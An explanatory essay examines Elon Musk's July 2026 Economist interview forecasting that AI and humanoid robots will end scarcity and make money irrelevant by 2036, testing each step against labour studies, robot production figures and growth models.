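# Elon Musk's July 2026 predictions of AI abundance, falling prices and the end of money by 2036

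## What Musk told The Economist in July 2026

In July 2026 Elon Musk predicted that artificial intelligence and robots would make money irrelevant by 2036. He was speaking in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of the British weekly The Economist. Musk runs the carmaker Tesla, which is developing humanoid robots, and the rocket company SpaceX, which now includes his AI developer, xAI, and its chatbot, Grok. He argued that machines would take over work, output would soar, prices would fall, governments would send people money, and eventually nobody would need the money.

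The two met at Tesla's factory in Texas. They recorded the conversation on July 20, and The Economist published it on July 23, according to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). SpaceX had gone public on June 12, which made Musk the world's first trillionaire (Fortune, 2026). This was his first extended interview since then, according to The Economist's own write-up, *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, which the Australian site The Nightly republished. SpaceX's value had meanwhile risen to $2.6 trillion and fallen back to $1.6 trillion, so many recent investors had reason to pay attention to his prediction that money would stop mattering.

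Musk called abundance "the most likely outcome", provided there is no third world war. The write-up quotes him only in fragments. The fullest record is a machine-made transcript of The Economist's 85-minute *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), which has no speaker labels and contains transcription errors. For example, in that transcript Musk names a global pandemic as something that could derail the forecast. *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of a ten-minute clip with the speakers named, instead has "global thermonuclear war". futurexlab (2026), in *イーロン・マスク インタビュー(全文)*, a Japanese translation of another machine transcript, also has nuclear war.

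### The five predictions, in order

Musk's predictions all start from the premise that AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence in roughly five years. Each prediction is clearly meant to lead to the next, and they are easier to judge in that order, but he did not present them that way. He made his remark about money less than five minutes into the conversation, while jobs, government checks and falling prices came up about half an hour later, partly in his answers to objections.

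Musk's predictions start from the claim that "AI will be able to do any job better than any person." He expects jobs done at a computer or on a phone to go first, "very soon". He said AI is already better than at least 90 percent of professional software engineers, and he expects it to reach what he calls Stockfish level, after the chess program that can beat any human player even when it runs on a small computer. Physical work has to wait for robots, which Musk described as "end effectors", an engineer's term for the gripper or tool at the end of a robot arm. A large AI model would do most of the thinking for them. People could still work if they wanted to, much as people grow tomatoes at home when the store sells better ones.

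The ten-year date for this step is a little less firm than the headlines suggest. Minton Beddoes, not Musk, summed up his view as a world where, within ten years, an artificial intelligence can do pretty much every job better. Musk did not dispute this, and near the end of the interview he put the "AI robot singularity" ten years away. He also moved between the claim that AI will be able to do jobs better than people and the stronger claim that it will have taken those jobs over, without noting the difference.

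Musk defined an economy as the production of goods and the provision of services. He argued that if vast numbers of robots, directed by vast amounts of machine intelligence, do this work, the result is a "quasi-infinite economy". His idea of abundance is that machines provide "more goods and services than any human could possibly consume".

Economists would describe that as the end of scarcity, the condition in which people want more of something than there is, so they need some rule for deciding who gets it. If a dentist has one free appointment on Friday and three people have a toothache, it could be allocated by price, by a waiting list or by the receptionist's judgment. Musk predicts that such rules will become unnecessary for nearly everything. He also gave a version in which "anyone can have anything they can think of", which is much more ambitious because people can think of a great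 deal that they could never consume.

Musk said inflation is "simply the ratio of money to goods and services". If output rises by 1,000 percent, to eleven times its original level, a government can create a lot of new money "in the database" and prices will still fall, as long as the money grows more slowly than output. He therefore predicted that "deflation will be the issue, not inflation."

Some coverage has Musk forecasting *disinflation*, which is a different thing. Take a weekly grocery shop that cost $100 last year and costs $110 today. If the same shop costs $112 next year, prices are still rising, only more slowly, and that is disinflation. Deflation means that the general level of prices falls: the shop costs $105 next year, and most other things have become cheaper as well. (A cheaper television on its own is neither.)

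In the July interview, Musk used the word "deflation". It occurs three times within about a minute of The Economist's recording, and it also appears in futurexlab's Japanese version and the magazine's write-up. Deflation is also the right word for his argument that output growing faster than money would lower prices. *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish news report from August, quotes Musk on "massive disinflation", but it is built around a statement he had made in the spring. A drop in inflation from 4 percent to 2 would be disinflation and would not confirm what Musk told Minton Beddoes.

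Musk's fourth prediction is that people without jobs will live on a "universal high income", his term for government payments large enough to give everyone a high standard of living without work. He had used the term in a post on X in April, as Colliander notes. Universal high income differs from the better-known universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment usually meant to cover basic needs. Musk also recommended a way to deliver the income, saying "the treasury should just simply issue people checks".

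Judging whether an income is high requires distinguishing nominal from real amounts. A nominal amount is counted in current money, and a real amount is corrected for changes in prices. A worker whose pay goes from $20 to $22 an hour while prices rise by 10 percent has a higher nominal wage but the same real wage. A treasury controls the amount of a check, but what the check will buy depends on how much there is to buy. Universal high income is therefore meaningful only as a promise about real income, and it depends heavily on the predictions about output and prices.

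Published accounts differ on who would pay. The Economist's write-up credits Musk with suggesting that large-scale redistribution of wealth may be needed, but on the recording "massive redistribution" is Minton Beddoes's phrase. She asked whether people like Musk would have to hand over a lot more to people who lose their jobs, perhaps through higher taxes on capital, and Musk replied with the line about checks. Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026), a trade-press report, is closer to his answer that governments will not need to raise taxes for these payments, since they can print the money and so prevent the deflation that robots cause. On Musk's account, newly created money need not take purchasing power from anybody, as redistribution does, because there will be so much more to buy.

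The final step in Musk's argument, "Money won't matter in 2036", was the most widely repeated. He had been saying similar things for a while, including in the run-up to the SpaceX listing. He told Minton Beddoes that people want money for goods and services such as food, housing, transport and entertainment, and that they would have no use for it if machines supplied more of these than anyone could consume. He granted that people will need money "between now and then".

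Musk talked about only one of the three functions economists usually give money, its use as a *means of payment*, as when a customer hands over $4 for a coffee. Money is also a *unit of account*, a common measure of worth that lets a family compare the rent on a bigger apartment with the cost of keeping a second car. And it is a *store of value*, so $500 put aside in June can pay for a new boiler in January. An economy with very cheap goods might still need a way to compare the costs of different uses of land or electricity, and people might still want to save, but Musk did not discuss either.

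The checks are also hard to reconcile with the end of money, since a check would be useless to people who no longer need money. The most natural reading is that the checks are for the years before 2036, but Musk did not say so, and he gave no date for the payments to start or stop.

### Where Minton Beddoes pressed

Minton Beddoes asked Musk directly for most of the missing details, but he changed the subject in several of his answers. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Melts Down Over Perfectly Normal Questions in Wild New Interview*, which is hostile to Musk throughout, fairly points out that he has said much of this before to podcasters who do not ask for specifics.

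She asked how Musk's companies would earn money in 2036, and in particular whether they would sell robots or keep them and sell what the robots make. Ownership matters because if a few firms own the machines, everyone else depends on the terms those firms set, however much the machines produce. Musk answered that it would be vanity to imagine himself controlling an AI vastly smarter than he is, and turned to the values such an AI ought to have. He did not say who would own the robots or their output.

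She told him that humanoid robots do not yet have the abilities his forecast requires for physical work. "Right," he said, and explained again how digital AI and robots would work together. He did not give a number of robots or a production schedule.

Minton Beddoes's longest line of questioning was about the transition from 2026 to abundance. She said that people are frightened for their jobs and that the result might be closer to a revolution than to an easy transition. Musk agreed that it would be "a bumpy road". He pointed out that "computer" was once a job title, that whole buildings of people used to calculate things like bank interest, and that hardly anyone would want that job back. He also recommended Iain Banks's Culture novels, science fiction about a society run by benevolent machine minds, as the best picture he knows of an AI future. Minton Beddoes had started reading them and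 did not find that future very appealing, because the humans in it have so little say.

Minton Beddoes then asked where the revenue for the checks would come from and whether the payments would simply cause inflation. Musk replied with the argument about money and output, which is the most complete economic reasoning in the interview. She did not dispute it. She said she was "perfectly willing to believe" him and returned to the politics, where Musk offered less substance. Asked what governments should do now, he said that AI companies should coordinate and point out problems in each other's models, which is a proposal about safety, not incomes.

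Asked whether he should pay more tax to fund transfers, Musk said he had already set the record for the most tax ever paid by one person, expected to pay "many trillions" in the end, and was fine with that. He thought taxation would matter less once money mattered less. The interviewer also raised the idea of giving the public shares in companies such as SpaceX and Tesla, similar to Alaska's state fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Musk answered that the stock market listing already allowed the public to buy shares. He then went through his own taxes, which he estimated would leave about a quarter of his wealth after his death. He did not make clear whether he would support giving shares to people who cannot afford to buy them.

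In the interview, Musk explained how prices would fall but said very little about how the rest of his plan would work. He did not say how large the payments would be, who would qualify, or whether countries without large AI industries could afford them. Nor did he say who would decide how much new money to create and when to stop. Advanced Television reported that he "wouldn't get into specifics". A ten-year forecast can reasonably leave some of this open, but the payments are supposed to support people through a difficult transition that, if Musk's dates are right, has more or less begun.

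Musk was also less strict about dates than his statement about 2036 implies. He told Minton Beddoes that his "batting average" as a forecaster is very high for a human, and that what he predicts will come to pass, "maybe not exactly in the timing that I thought". He said this about his predictions in general, and it makes them harder to test. Without a date, the forecast that money will become irrelevant cannot really be checked, and it would be of little use to someone deciding today whether to save for retirement.

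Any of the five predictions could fail while the others hold. Software could take over most office work while rents keep climbing. Output could grow tenfold while the central bank creates enough money to keep prices rising by 2 percent a year. Prices could fall sharply and a legislature could still refuse to send anyone a check. People could receive checks every month for decades and still care about money as much as they do now. Good evidence for one prediction is therefore only weak evidence for the next, so each has to be examined separately.

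## The prediction that machines will do most work within ten years

Musk predicts that AI will take over most jobs done at a computer, that humanoid robots will take over most physical jobs, and that work will become "optional". He is more certain about the direction than the date. The Economist wrote that he expects this "eventually". Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be*, reported that he told an investment forum in Washington in November 2025 that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years, "like playing sports or a video game". Coacci (2025), in *Forget the four-day workweek, Elon Musk predicts you won’t have to work*, gave his estimate as "less than 20 years". In July 2026 he did not dispute Minton Beddoes's figure of ten years, which moved him to the early end of his own range.

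Work is already optional for anyone with enough savings. For everyone else, it becomes optional only if they have another source of income, so the claim that work will be optional depends on the later prediction about government payments. This section covers only whether machines will do most of the work that people now do.

This prediction combines three claims, about capability, cost and adoption, that can come true years apart. For example, a robot might be able to fold towels as well as a hotel's staff before it can do so for less than their wages, and it might take years more for most hotels to buy the robots and reorganize their laundries around them. Musk's statement that AI "will be able to do any job" better than any person is about capability. His prediction that work will become optional also requires adoption nearly everywhere, but most of the evidence that people cite for it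 is about capability.

### What AI and robots can do in late 2026

For office work, Musk's timetable is not especially aggressive. Fortune reported him saying that AI can already do "probably half or more" of the jobs that do not involve "shaping atoms". The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario "AI 2027", expects the rest to follow sooner than he does. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress a lot. They gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before this update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50 percent chance that the AI researcher would arrive before 2029.

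The group's main evidence for this forecast is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. AI research may also be unusually easy to automate, because so much of it happens on computers and experiments can often be scored within hours. Still, the group studies the question closely and has moved its predicted dates much earlier. If it is even roughly right, AI will be able to do most digital work well before 2036. Cost and slow adoption could then keep people in those jobs. An accountant whose work an AI could do in 2028 may keep doing it for years because clients want a person they can call or hold legally responsible.

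The evidence on robots is thinner. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines, with 96 percent success. This is stronger evidence than a stage demonstration because the robot did real work in a factory. But car plants are among the most orderly workplaces, and picking and packing is a small part of what people do there. If the success rate applies to each part, a robot that handles 1,000 parts in a shift would fail on about 40 of them, and somebody would have to sort those out.

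In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That failure rate is too high for a job, and the simulation leaves out problems such as worn gears and slippery floors. Still, it is striking that a general-purpose language model could do this at all. The result supports Musk's picture of robots as bodies controlled mostly by a large AI model. If he is right, improvements to the model would improve every robot that runs it.

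So robots can do some physical tasks well in controlled places, and general models can do a wider range of them badly. Neither result comes close to showing that machines can do "any job", and neither test measured work like a plumber's under an unfamiliar sink.

### What has happened to jobs so far

If machines were already taking over work on a large scale, employment figures should show it. Researchers have focused mostly on young people, because the easiest way for a firm to reduce its workforce is to stop hiring beginners.

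Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), at Stanford, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, meaning those with many tasks that AI could do, was 19 percent below that of their peers. The gap is large, and it is what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners. But it is a difference between groups of workers, not a fall in total employment, so it does not mean that AI has eliminated 19 percent of jobs, even for this age group. The comparison also cannot by itself rule out other causes that affected the same occupations, such as software firms cutting back after hiring too many people. The paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", which is a reason not to read too much into the gap.

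The Banque de France reached a similar result in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than elsewhere, but the bank found no discernible fall in total headcount. If a firm stops replacing people who leave, its hiring falls at once but its headcount shrinks slowly. The drop in hiring could therefore be an early sign of much larger job losses or a modest change that goes no further, and four years of data aren't enough to tell which.

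Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This is a useful check on the other two studies, because whatever made it harder for young cooks and warehouse workers to find jobs probably affected young programmers too. AI may still have reduced hiring, but a fall in hiring is weak evidence that it did.

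None of these studies tested humanoid robots, which were hardly in use anywhere, and all of them cover a period when most AI systems were much weaker than those available now. They cannot rule out full automation by 2036, but they show how far there is to go. For machines to do half of today's work by then, the hours that people spend on it would have to fall by about 7 percent a year, starting now. In the United States, where about 160 million people work, that is equivalent to roughly 11 million jobs in the first year. If the decline starts only in 2030, it has to be about 11 percent a year. People might move into new kinds of work, which would hide some of the decline in total hours, but it would still show in the occupations that machines took over, and the researchers found nothing of that size.

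### How many robots it would take

Automating physical work requires building machines as well as software. On October 21, 2026, Tesla announced that production of its robot, Optimus, had started at its factory in Fremont, California, and that the first robots to meet its standard for mass production had come off the line. 易 (2026) noted in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, a report for the Chinese business site Huxiu, that Tesla gave no figures for output, orders or sales and left the entry for Optimus capacity blank.

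Tesla's targets are much larger. It designed the first Fremont line to make 1 million robots a year, and it is building a second line in Texas with a long-term goal of 10 million. Musk told investors that making 20,000 a week, about the Fremont line's full capacity, was at least another year away. He expected deliveries to other companies around the end of 2027 and told investors not to count on large sales that year. *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026) reports that he gave the same timeframe in December, again without saying how many robots.

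Actual output is unknown, so any calculation has to start from the targets. This one assumes that Tesla builds 1 million robots in 2028, which is about the most favorable reading of Musk's timetable. It also assumes that each robot works at a person's pace for 6,000 hours a year, a little over 16 hours a day, and wears out after five years. If 3.6 billion people work 2,000 hours a year each, they work 7.2 trillion hours in total. If half of those hours are physical work, robots would have to do half of that physical work, about the least that could count as "most physical jobs". That is 1.8 trillion hours a year, a quarter of all human working time, and it would take 300 million robots.

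Because a robot lasts five years, the ones at work at the end of 2036 are those built from 2032 to 2036. If output starts at 1 million in 2028 and is multiplied by *r* each year, their number in millions is

*r*⁴ + *r*⁵ + *r*⁶ + *r*⁷ + *r*⁸ = 300,

which gives *r* ≈ 1.86. Output has to grow by 86 percent a year for eight years, and reach about 145 million robots in 2036 alone. Tesla made 464,391 cars in the third quarter of 2026, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a report by the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology. At that rate it would need 78 years to make 145 million cars.

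The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Case | Robots needed | Yearly growth in output | Output in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, 1 million robots built in 2028 | 300 million | 86% | about 145 million |
| World, 1 million not reached until 2030 | 300 million | 137% | about 175 million |
| World, robots half as fast as people | 600 million | 105% | about 315 million |
| United States only, 1 million built in 2028 | 12 million | 15% | about 3 million |

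The last row, which assumes 160 million workers at 1,800 hours a year and that every robot stays in the country, is surprisingly favorable to Musk. The number of robots needed does not rule out his prediction for a rich country. If Tesla builds a million robots in 2028, output growth of 15 percent a year would be enough to cover half of America's physical work by 2036, and the Texas plant's target would be more than three times what is needed. To do the same worldwide, output would have to almost double every year. Other manufacturers would contribute, and Musk praised China's robot companies in his interview with The Economist.

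The weaker assumptions are that the first million robots get built on time and that each then does a person's work for five years. Musk told investors in October that the robot's intelligence, mechanical reliability and working life still needed work. These problems raise the hourly cost of using it. A $30,000 robot that works 6,000 hours a year for five years costs $1 an hour to own. If it works 2,000 hours and wears out after a year, it costs $15 an hour, before electricity, repairs and the wages of whoever supervises it. At that price many employers would keep their staff, particularly outside the richest countries.

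### Why Marinescu expects slower change

Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees with Musk that work is heading toward full automation but doubts his date. The reasons she gave Rogelberg mostly concern machines rather than AI itself.

Robots are expensive, and their price has not fallen the way the price of AI has. Rogelberg cited figures from Ramp, a company that tracks what firms spend on AI, showing that the price firms paid for a million tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process, fell from $10 to $2.50 in the year to April 2025. Marinescu explains the difference by decreasing returns. People have been building machines at scale since the industrial revolution, so they found the easy improvements long ago and each further one takes more effort. Robots also spread slowly because they are specialized. One that welds car doors is of no use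 to a hospital laundry. Even where AI software works, workplaces have adopted it more slowly than many people expected. In October 2025 the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, had found no "discernible disruption" in the broader US labor market since the release of ChatGPT three years earlier.

The obvious reply is that AI can speed up robotics. Returns decrease when a limited number of human engineers work on an old technology. If AI can do the work of a very large number of engineers, it can search through designs for joints, motors and factory layouts far faster than people have, and progress might pick up again even though each improvement is harder to find. The reply is even stronger against Marinescu's point about specialization, which dates from late 2025, a year before Artificial Analysis had a language model driving a simulated humanoid. A humanoid that can switch between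 tasks by running different software would not need a separate design for each trade. It would also be worth making in very large numbers, which usually brings prices down.

But much of Tesla's delay comes from manufacturing and supply rather than design. Optimus reportedly has about 10,000 parts, and production can go only as fast as the slowest supplier. On an earlier call with investors, Musk called it "the hardest product to scale manufacturing that we've ever made", according to the transcript on AllMind. An electric car can use wheels, windshields and mirrors from existing suppliers. For Optimus, he said, "there is no supply chain", so Tesla has to create one or make the parts itself. The hands remain the hardest hardware, with custom gears that have to survive years of gripping. AI may shorten the planning, but someone still has to build the factories, order the tooling and run the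 hands long enough to learn when they fail.

Training the robots also takes time in the physical world. Tesla plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of them to practice tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. It intends to combine this practice with video and human demonstrations, so it evidently does not expect simulation alone to be enough.

Marinescu's case therefore looks strongest for the next few years, when companies have to produce the parts, build the factories and collect the training data all at once. It gets weaker toward 2036 if they succeed, because mass production and better models would then both speed up automation. AI research does least to answer her argument about adoption. A hospital still has to trust a robot near patients, and its insurer has to agree.

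### Musk's earlier dates

Musk has been predicting one kind of robot, the self-driving car, for more than a decade. Geekweek Interia's *Pieniądze przestaną istnieć do 2036 r. Elon Musk zapowiada raj bez pracy*, a Polish article from August 2026, lists his predictions. In October 2015 he expected full autonomy in about three years. In January 2016 he said that within two years owners would be able to summon their cars from across the country, and that June he called autonomous driving essentially a solved problem. In November 2018 he moved the goal to 2019. In 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

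Geekweek Interia reported that on May 28, 2026, Tesla had 42 registered driverless vehicles offering rides in Texas and its competitor Waymo had 577. Tesla still did not sell a fully autonomous car to the public.

The technology did eventually come, though. Tesla began using the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, for rides in Austin on September 3, 2026. By the end of that month, its robotaxis had reportedly driven nearly 3.2 million kilometers without a driver, an eightfold increase on the previous quarter. Regulation has been slower to settle, and the US road safety agency sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards. The Cybercab's first rides came almost eleven years after the October 2015 forecast, instead of the three predicted. Stretching the ten-year prediction about work by the same factor would move its date to the early 2060s.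 That is a crude way to correct a forecast, especially now that AI is improving much faster than in 2015, but it is a reason not to take 2036 at face value.

His record on more recent deadlines is mixed. On Tesla's earnings call in October 2025, he said he expected "no safety drivers in at least large parts of Austin" by the end of the year, according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. A safety driver is an employee who rides along to take over if the software fails. The company also expected to run robotaxis in eight to ten metropolitan areas by the end of 2025, according to Tesla North's summary, *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Removing the safety drivers from a few cars could technically meet the Austin promise, because a small fleet can cover a large area while carrying very few passengers. Five months after the deadline, the fleet was small, with 42 vehicles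 in all of Texas.

Musk had predicted 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025. *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* (techyes, 2026) judged it unlikely that he met this target. Tesla's October 2026 announcement supports this, because it described the robots then leaving the Fremont line as the company's first to reach mass-production quality, so any earlier ones were in effect prototypes. But Tesla did start an Optimus production line toward the end of 2026, as forecast on the October 2025 call.

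Musk has lately been fairly reliable in predicting when Tesla will start making a product, but much less so in predicting how many it will make. A line designed to make a million robots a year opened on schedule, but he now says reaching that rate will take at least another year, and Tesla does not publish how many robots it makes. Whether machines do most physical work by 2036 depends on how many are made, so his accuracy about start dates is little help in judging that prediction.

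## The prediction of more goods and services than people can use

Musk expects machines to produce more than people could consume, with most of the output coming from robots. In October 2026 he estimated that AI confined to a screen would enlarge the world economy by 20 to 30 percent at most, according to InternetUA's *Без грошей і роботи* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of his interview for the series The Builders. That would be up to $30 trillion a year, a large sum but, in his view, not a fundamental change. He compared such AI to dolphins and whales, which are very intelligent but can do little to change the world without hands. He thinks the economy could grow to a million times its present size once AI can handle physical objects and industry spreads into space.

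His estimate for the next ten years is smaller. On September 1 he told a G20 technology meeting that in ten years there would be "well over a billion humanoid robots", each producing five times as much as a human worker, according to IANS's *Musk warns G20 of looming AI power crunch* (2026). A Hong Kong report, 信報財經新聞's *AI+機械人丨馬斯克料全球經濟增長逾10倍 機械人生產力是人類5倍*, said he thought the world economy could become more than ten times as large with robots added to AI. The Standard's *Elon Musk says AI will add US$30 trillion to global economy* described this as growth that could be "10 times more", which might only mean ten times the 20 to 30 percent. But InternetUA also understood him to mean a tenfold economy, which is the more likely reading and much easier to test than "more than people can consume".

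### How robots could remove the limit on output

Musk explained the mechanism to Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, at Davos in January 2026. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he said that economic output is the average productivity per robot times the number of robots. Unlike in today's economy, human workers do not contribute to output in this formula.

A bakery with one baker gains a lot from a second oven but almost nothing from a tenth, because the baker cannot keep it filled. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that people have so far accumulated machines until human labor became the bottleneck. Robots that could do everything the baker does would remove that bottleneck, so ten ovens with ten robots would make ten times as much bread as one of each, given enough flour. If robots can also build ovens and more robots, some of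 each year's output adds to the next year's capacity, and output grows with the stock of machines.

How fast it grows depends on three numbers:

*g* = *v* × *a* − *d*

Here *g* is the yearly growth of output, *v* is the share of output that people invest in new machines, *a* is the value that a dollar's worth of machines produces in a year, and *d* is the fraction of machines that wears out each year. As realistic values, Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that the economy invests 20 percent of its output, that 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, and that its capital is worth two and a half years of output, so there are 40 cents of yearly output for each dollar of capital. With these values, *g* is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.03, or 3 percent a year.

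This is about as fast as the world economy already grows. So taking people out of production doesn't speed up growth by itself; it only means that growth no longer has to slow down when the workers run out. To grow tenfold in ten years, this economy would have to either invest 77 percent of its output, leaving 23 percent to consume, or have machines that produce about $1.55 a year for every dollar they cost, nearly four times as much as now.

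Musk's robots would easily meet that condition if the robot were the only cost. A $30,000 robot that produces five times as much as the average worker in the world would make almost $140,000 worth of goods a year, or more than $4 for each dollar it cost. But the average worker's output also depends on buildings, tools, materials and electricity, and the robot needs those too. The calculation should include their cost, and robots won't make them cheap until they can produce most of them.

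Growth is also likely to start slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects a gradual start because people have to help build the first capable robots. Musk also told the G20 that the "recursive effect" of robots making robots would develop slowly and then take off. A slow start would make the ten-year deadline much harder to meet. If the world economy grows by 3 percent a year until the end of 2031, it will have to grow by 54 percent a year for the following five years to reach ten times its present size.

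### What a tenfold economy would mean

To grow tenfold in ten years, an economy must grow by about 25.9 percent a year, doubling roughly every three years. At 3 percent a year, it would grow by 34 percent over the decade. Musk's estimate for digital AI would add between 1.8 and 2.7 percent a year if the gain arrived evenly over ten years. That would be an exceptional boom for a rich country, but it would fall far short of abundance.

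Musk's robots would not obviously produce tenfold growth either. A billion robots that each do the work of five people are equivalent to 5 billion workers. Adding them to the world's current workforce of about 3.6 billion would bring the total to 8.6 billion, only 2.4 times as many as now. That is consistent with his statement that the robots would be "more productive than all humans combined".

The figures do work if he meant five times the output of an *American* worker. The United States produces roughly $30 trillion a year with 160 million workers, or about $190,000 each. A billion robots each producing five times that much would add $940 trillion to a world economy that Musk puts at about $100 trillion. It is unclear from reports of the speech which worker he meant. To put a billion robots to work by the end of 2036, production would have to more than double every year, under the assumptions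 used earlier for Tesla of a million robots built in 2028 and a working life of five years.

An economy ten times as large might still not satisfy everyone. Divided equally among the world's 8.2 billion people, $1,000 trillion is about $122,000 each, roughly a third more than the United States produces per person today. Most of the world would be much better off, but Americans still want more, including the richest, who consume far more than $122,000 a year. Musk told Fink that robots would eventually "saturate" human needs, leaving people unable to think of anything more to ask for. That would require much more than tenfold growth, or for people's wants to stop growing as their incomes rise.

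Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's output, might also miss some of this abundance. When something becomes nearly free, people spend little on it, so even a huge increase in its quantity adds little to GDP. A household with a robot that cooks and cleans all day might feel much richer than it looks in the statistics. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore treats the growth of factories, buildings and manufactured goods separately from GDP. If Musk's robots arrive, the number of homes and kilowatt-hours produced may be a fairer test of his prediction than GDP.

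### How bottlenecks hold output back

A bottleneck is an input or task that stays scarce and limits total output however cheap everything else becomes. Suppose a house takes 100 days to build, and machines can speed up 80 days of the work but not the other 20. If the machines do their part ten times faster, that part takes 8 days and the whole house takes 28, so the crew can build about 3.6 houses in the time it used to need for one. Even if the machines become infinitely fast, the house still takes 20 days, so the crew can build at most five times as many houses as before.

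For a whole economy, the size of this effect depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for a lack of another. It is close to zero for left and right shoes, because extra left shoes are useless without right ones. If it is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one input can make output unlimited even though everything else stays scarce. With σ = 0.5, the formula for the economy has the same form as the calculation for the house:

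*M* = 1 / (*s*/*x* + (1 − *s*))

*M* is total output as a multiple of today's. The automated share, *s*, is the share of today's total costs that goes to tasks machines take over, and *x* is how many times more of those tasks the economy can then do. The remaining share, 1 − *s*, goes to tasks that do not improve. With *s* = 0.8 and *x* = 10, *M* is 1 / (0.08 + 0.2), or about 3.6. As *x* grows without limit, *s*/*x* approaches 0 and *M* approaches 1 / 0.2, which is 5.

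Jones and Tonetti, who are growth economists at Stanford, give the limit for any elasticity below 1. If machines become infinitely productive at their share of the tasks and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The result is extremely sensitive to σ:

| Automated share of costs | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
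| 80% | 2 times | 5 times | 125 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. At that value, even infinitely productive machines would have to take over tasks that make up 99.5 percent of costs before output could reach ten times its present level. At 0.5, the share would be 90 percent.

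The top row is close to Musk's view of digital AI. Jones and Tonetti find that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all paid work, which accounts for about a third of GDP, output would rise by only 18 percent. For software alone, at 2 percent of GDP, the gain is less than 1 percent. Musk's 20 to 30 percent corresponds to an elasticity between about 0.31 and 0.39, only a little above theirs, though he may well have reached his figure in some other way. He and the economists known for doubting explosive growth hardly disagree about what AI can do without bodies, but they do disagree about robots.

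Decent evidence supports the low elasticity. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates of how easily machines substitute for labor, mostly between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that the elasticity between individual tasks should be lower still. They also note that a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Computing became so cheap that it takes a smaller share of income even though people use vastly more of it, as one would expect if it cannot easily replace other things.

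Still, all these estimates come from economies in which machines could do only some jobs, so they may be a poor guide to one in which machines can learn nearly any job. Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.75 also raises the limit at 80 percent automation from 2 to 125, which makes it risky to rely heavily on any single row of the table.

### Whether the bottlenecks can shrink

In the formula, *s* does not have to stay at 0.8. If the remaining 20 percent of tasks limits the whole economy, people will try very hard to automate those tasks too. When *x* is 10, the tasks not yet automated make up 71 percent of all costs, up from 20 percent. Anyone who could automate half of them would make a fortune, and the ceiling on output would double from five times today's level to ten.

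This is also roughly how growth has worked in the past. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. They calculate that 87 percent of the productivity growth after 1950 would not have happened if existing machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks. One weakness is that they got the automation figures by asking ChatGPT's research tool, which they call a "heroic measurement". But their broader point, that continuing to automate more tasks helps growth, favors Musk's prediction.

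Whether machines can do the last few percent of work depends on what that work is. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people will probably do for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Musk, by contrast, expects robots to do such work. At Davos, he gave caring for elderly parents as one of his main examples of what people would want a robot for, because there are too few young people to do it.

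A model can't settle this, because the answer has to be built into the model as an assumption. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) defines a bottleneck task as one where total output can grow without limit only if the amount of the task done, or the value of doing a little more of it, also grows without limit. The paper then assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks. Its title refers to Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, like walking across a cluttered room, tend to be hard for machines. But if computing power becomes unlimited, human labor is sure to last in this model only if automating at least one essential physical task would be infinitely expensive. That is a very strong condition, but for a forecast about 2036, it would be enough for automating such a task to stay expensive for ten years.

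### What growth models predict

Jones and Tonetti also built a model in which automation speeds itself up. Machines help produce ideas, better ideas lead to better machines, and those machines take over more tasks. They ran it with two speeds of improvement.

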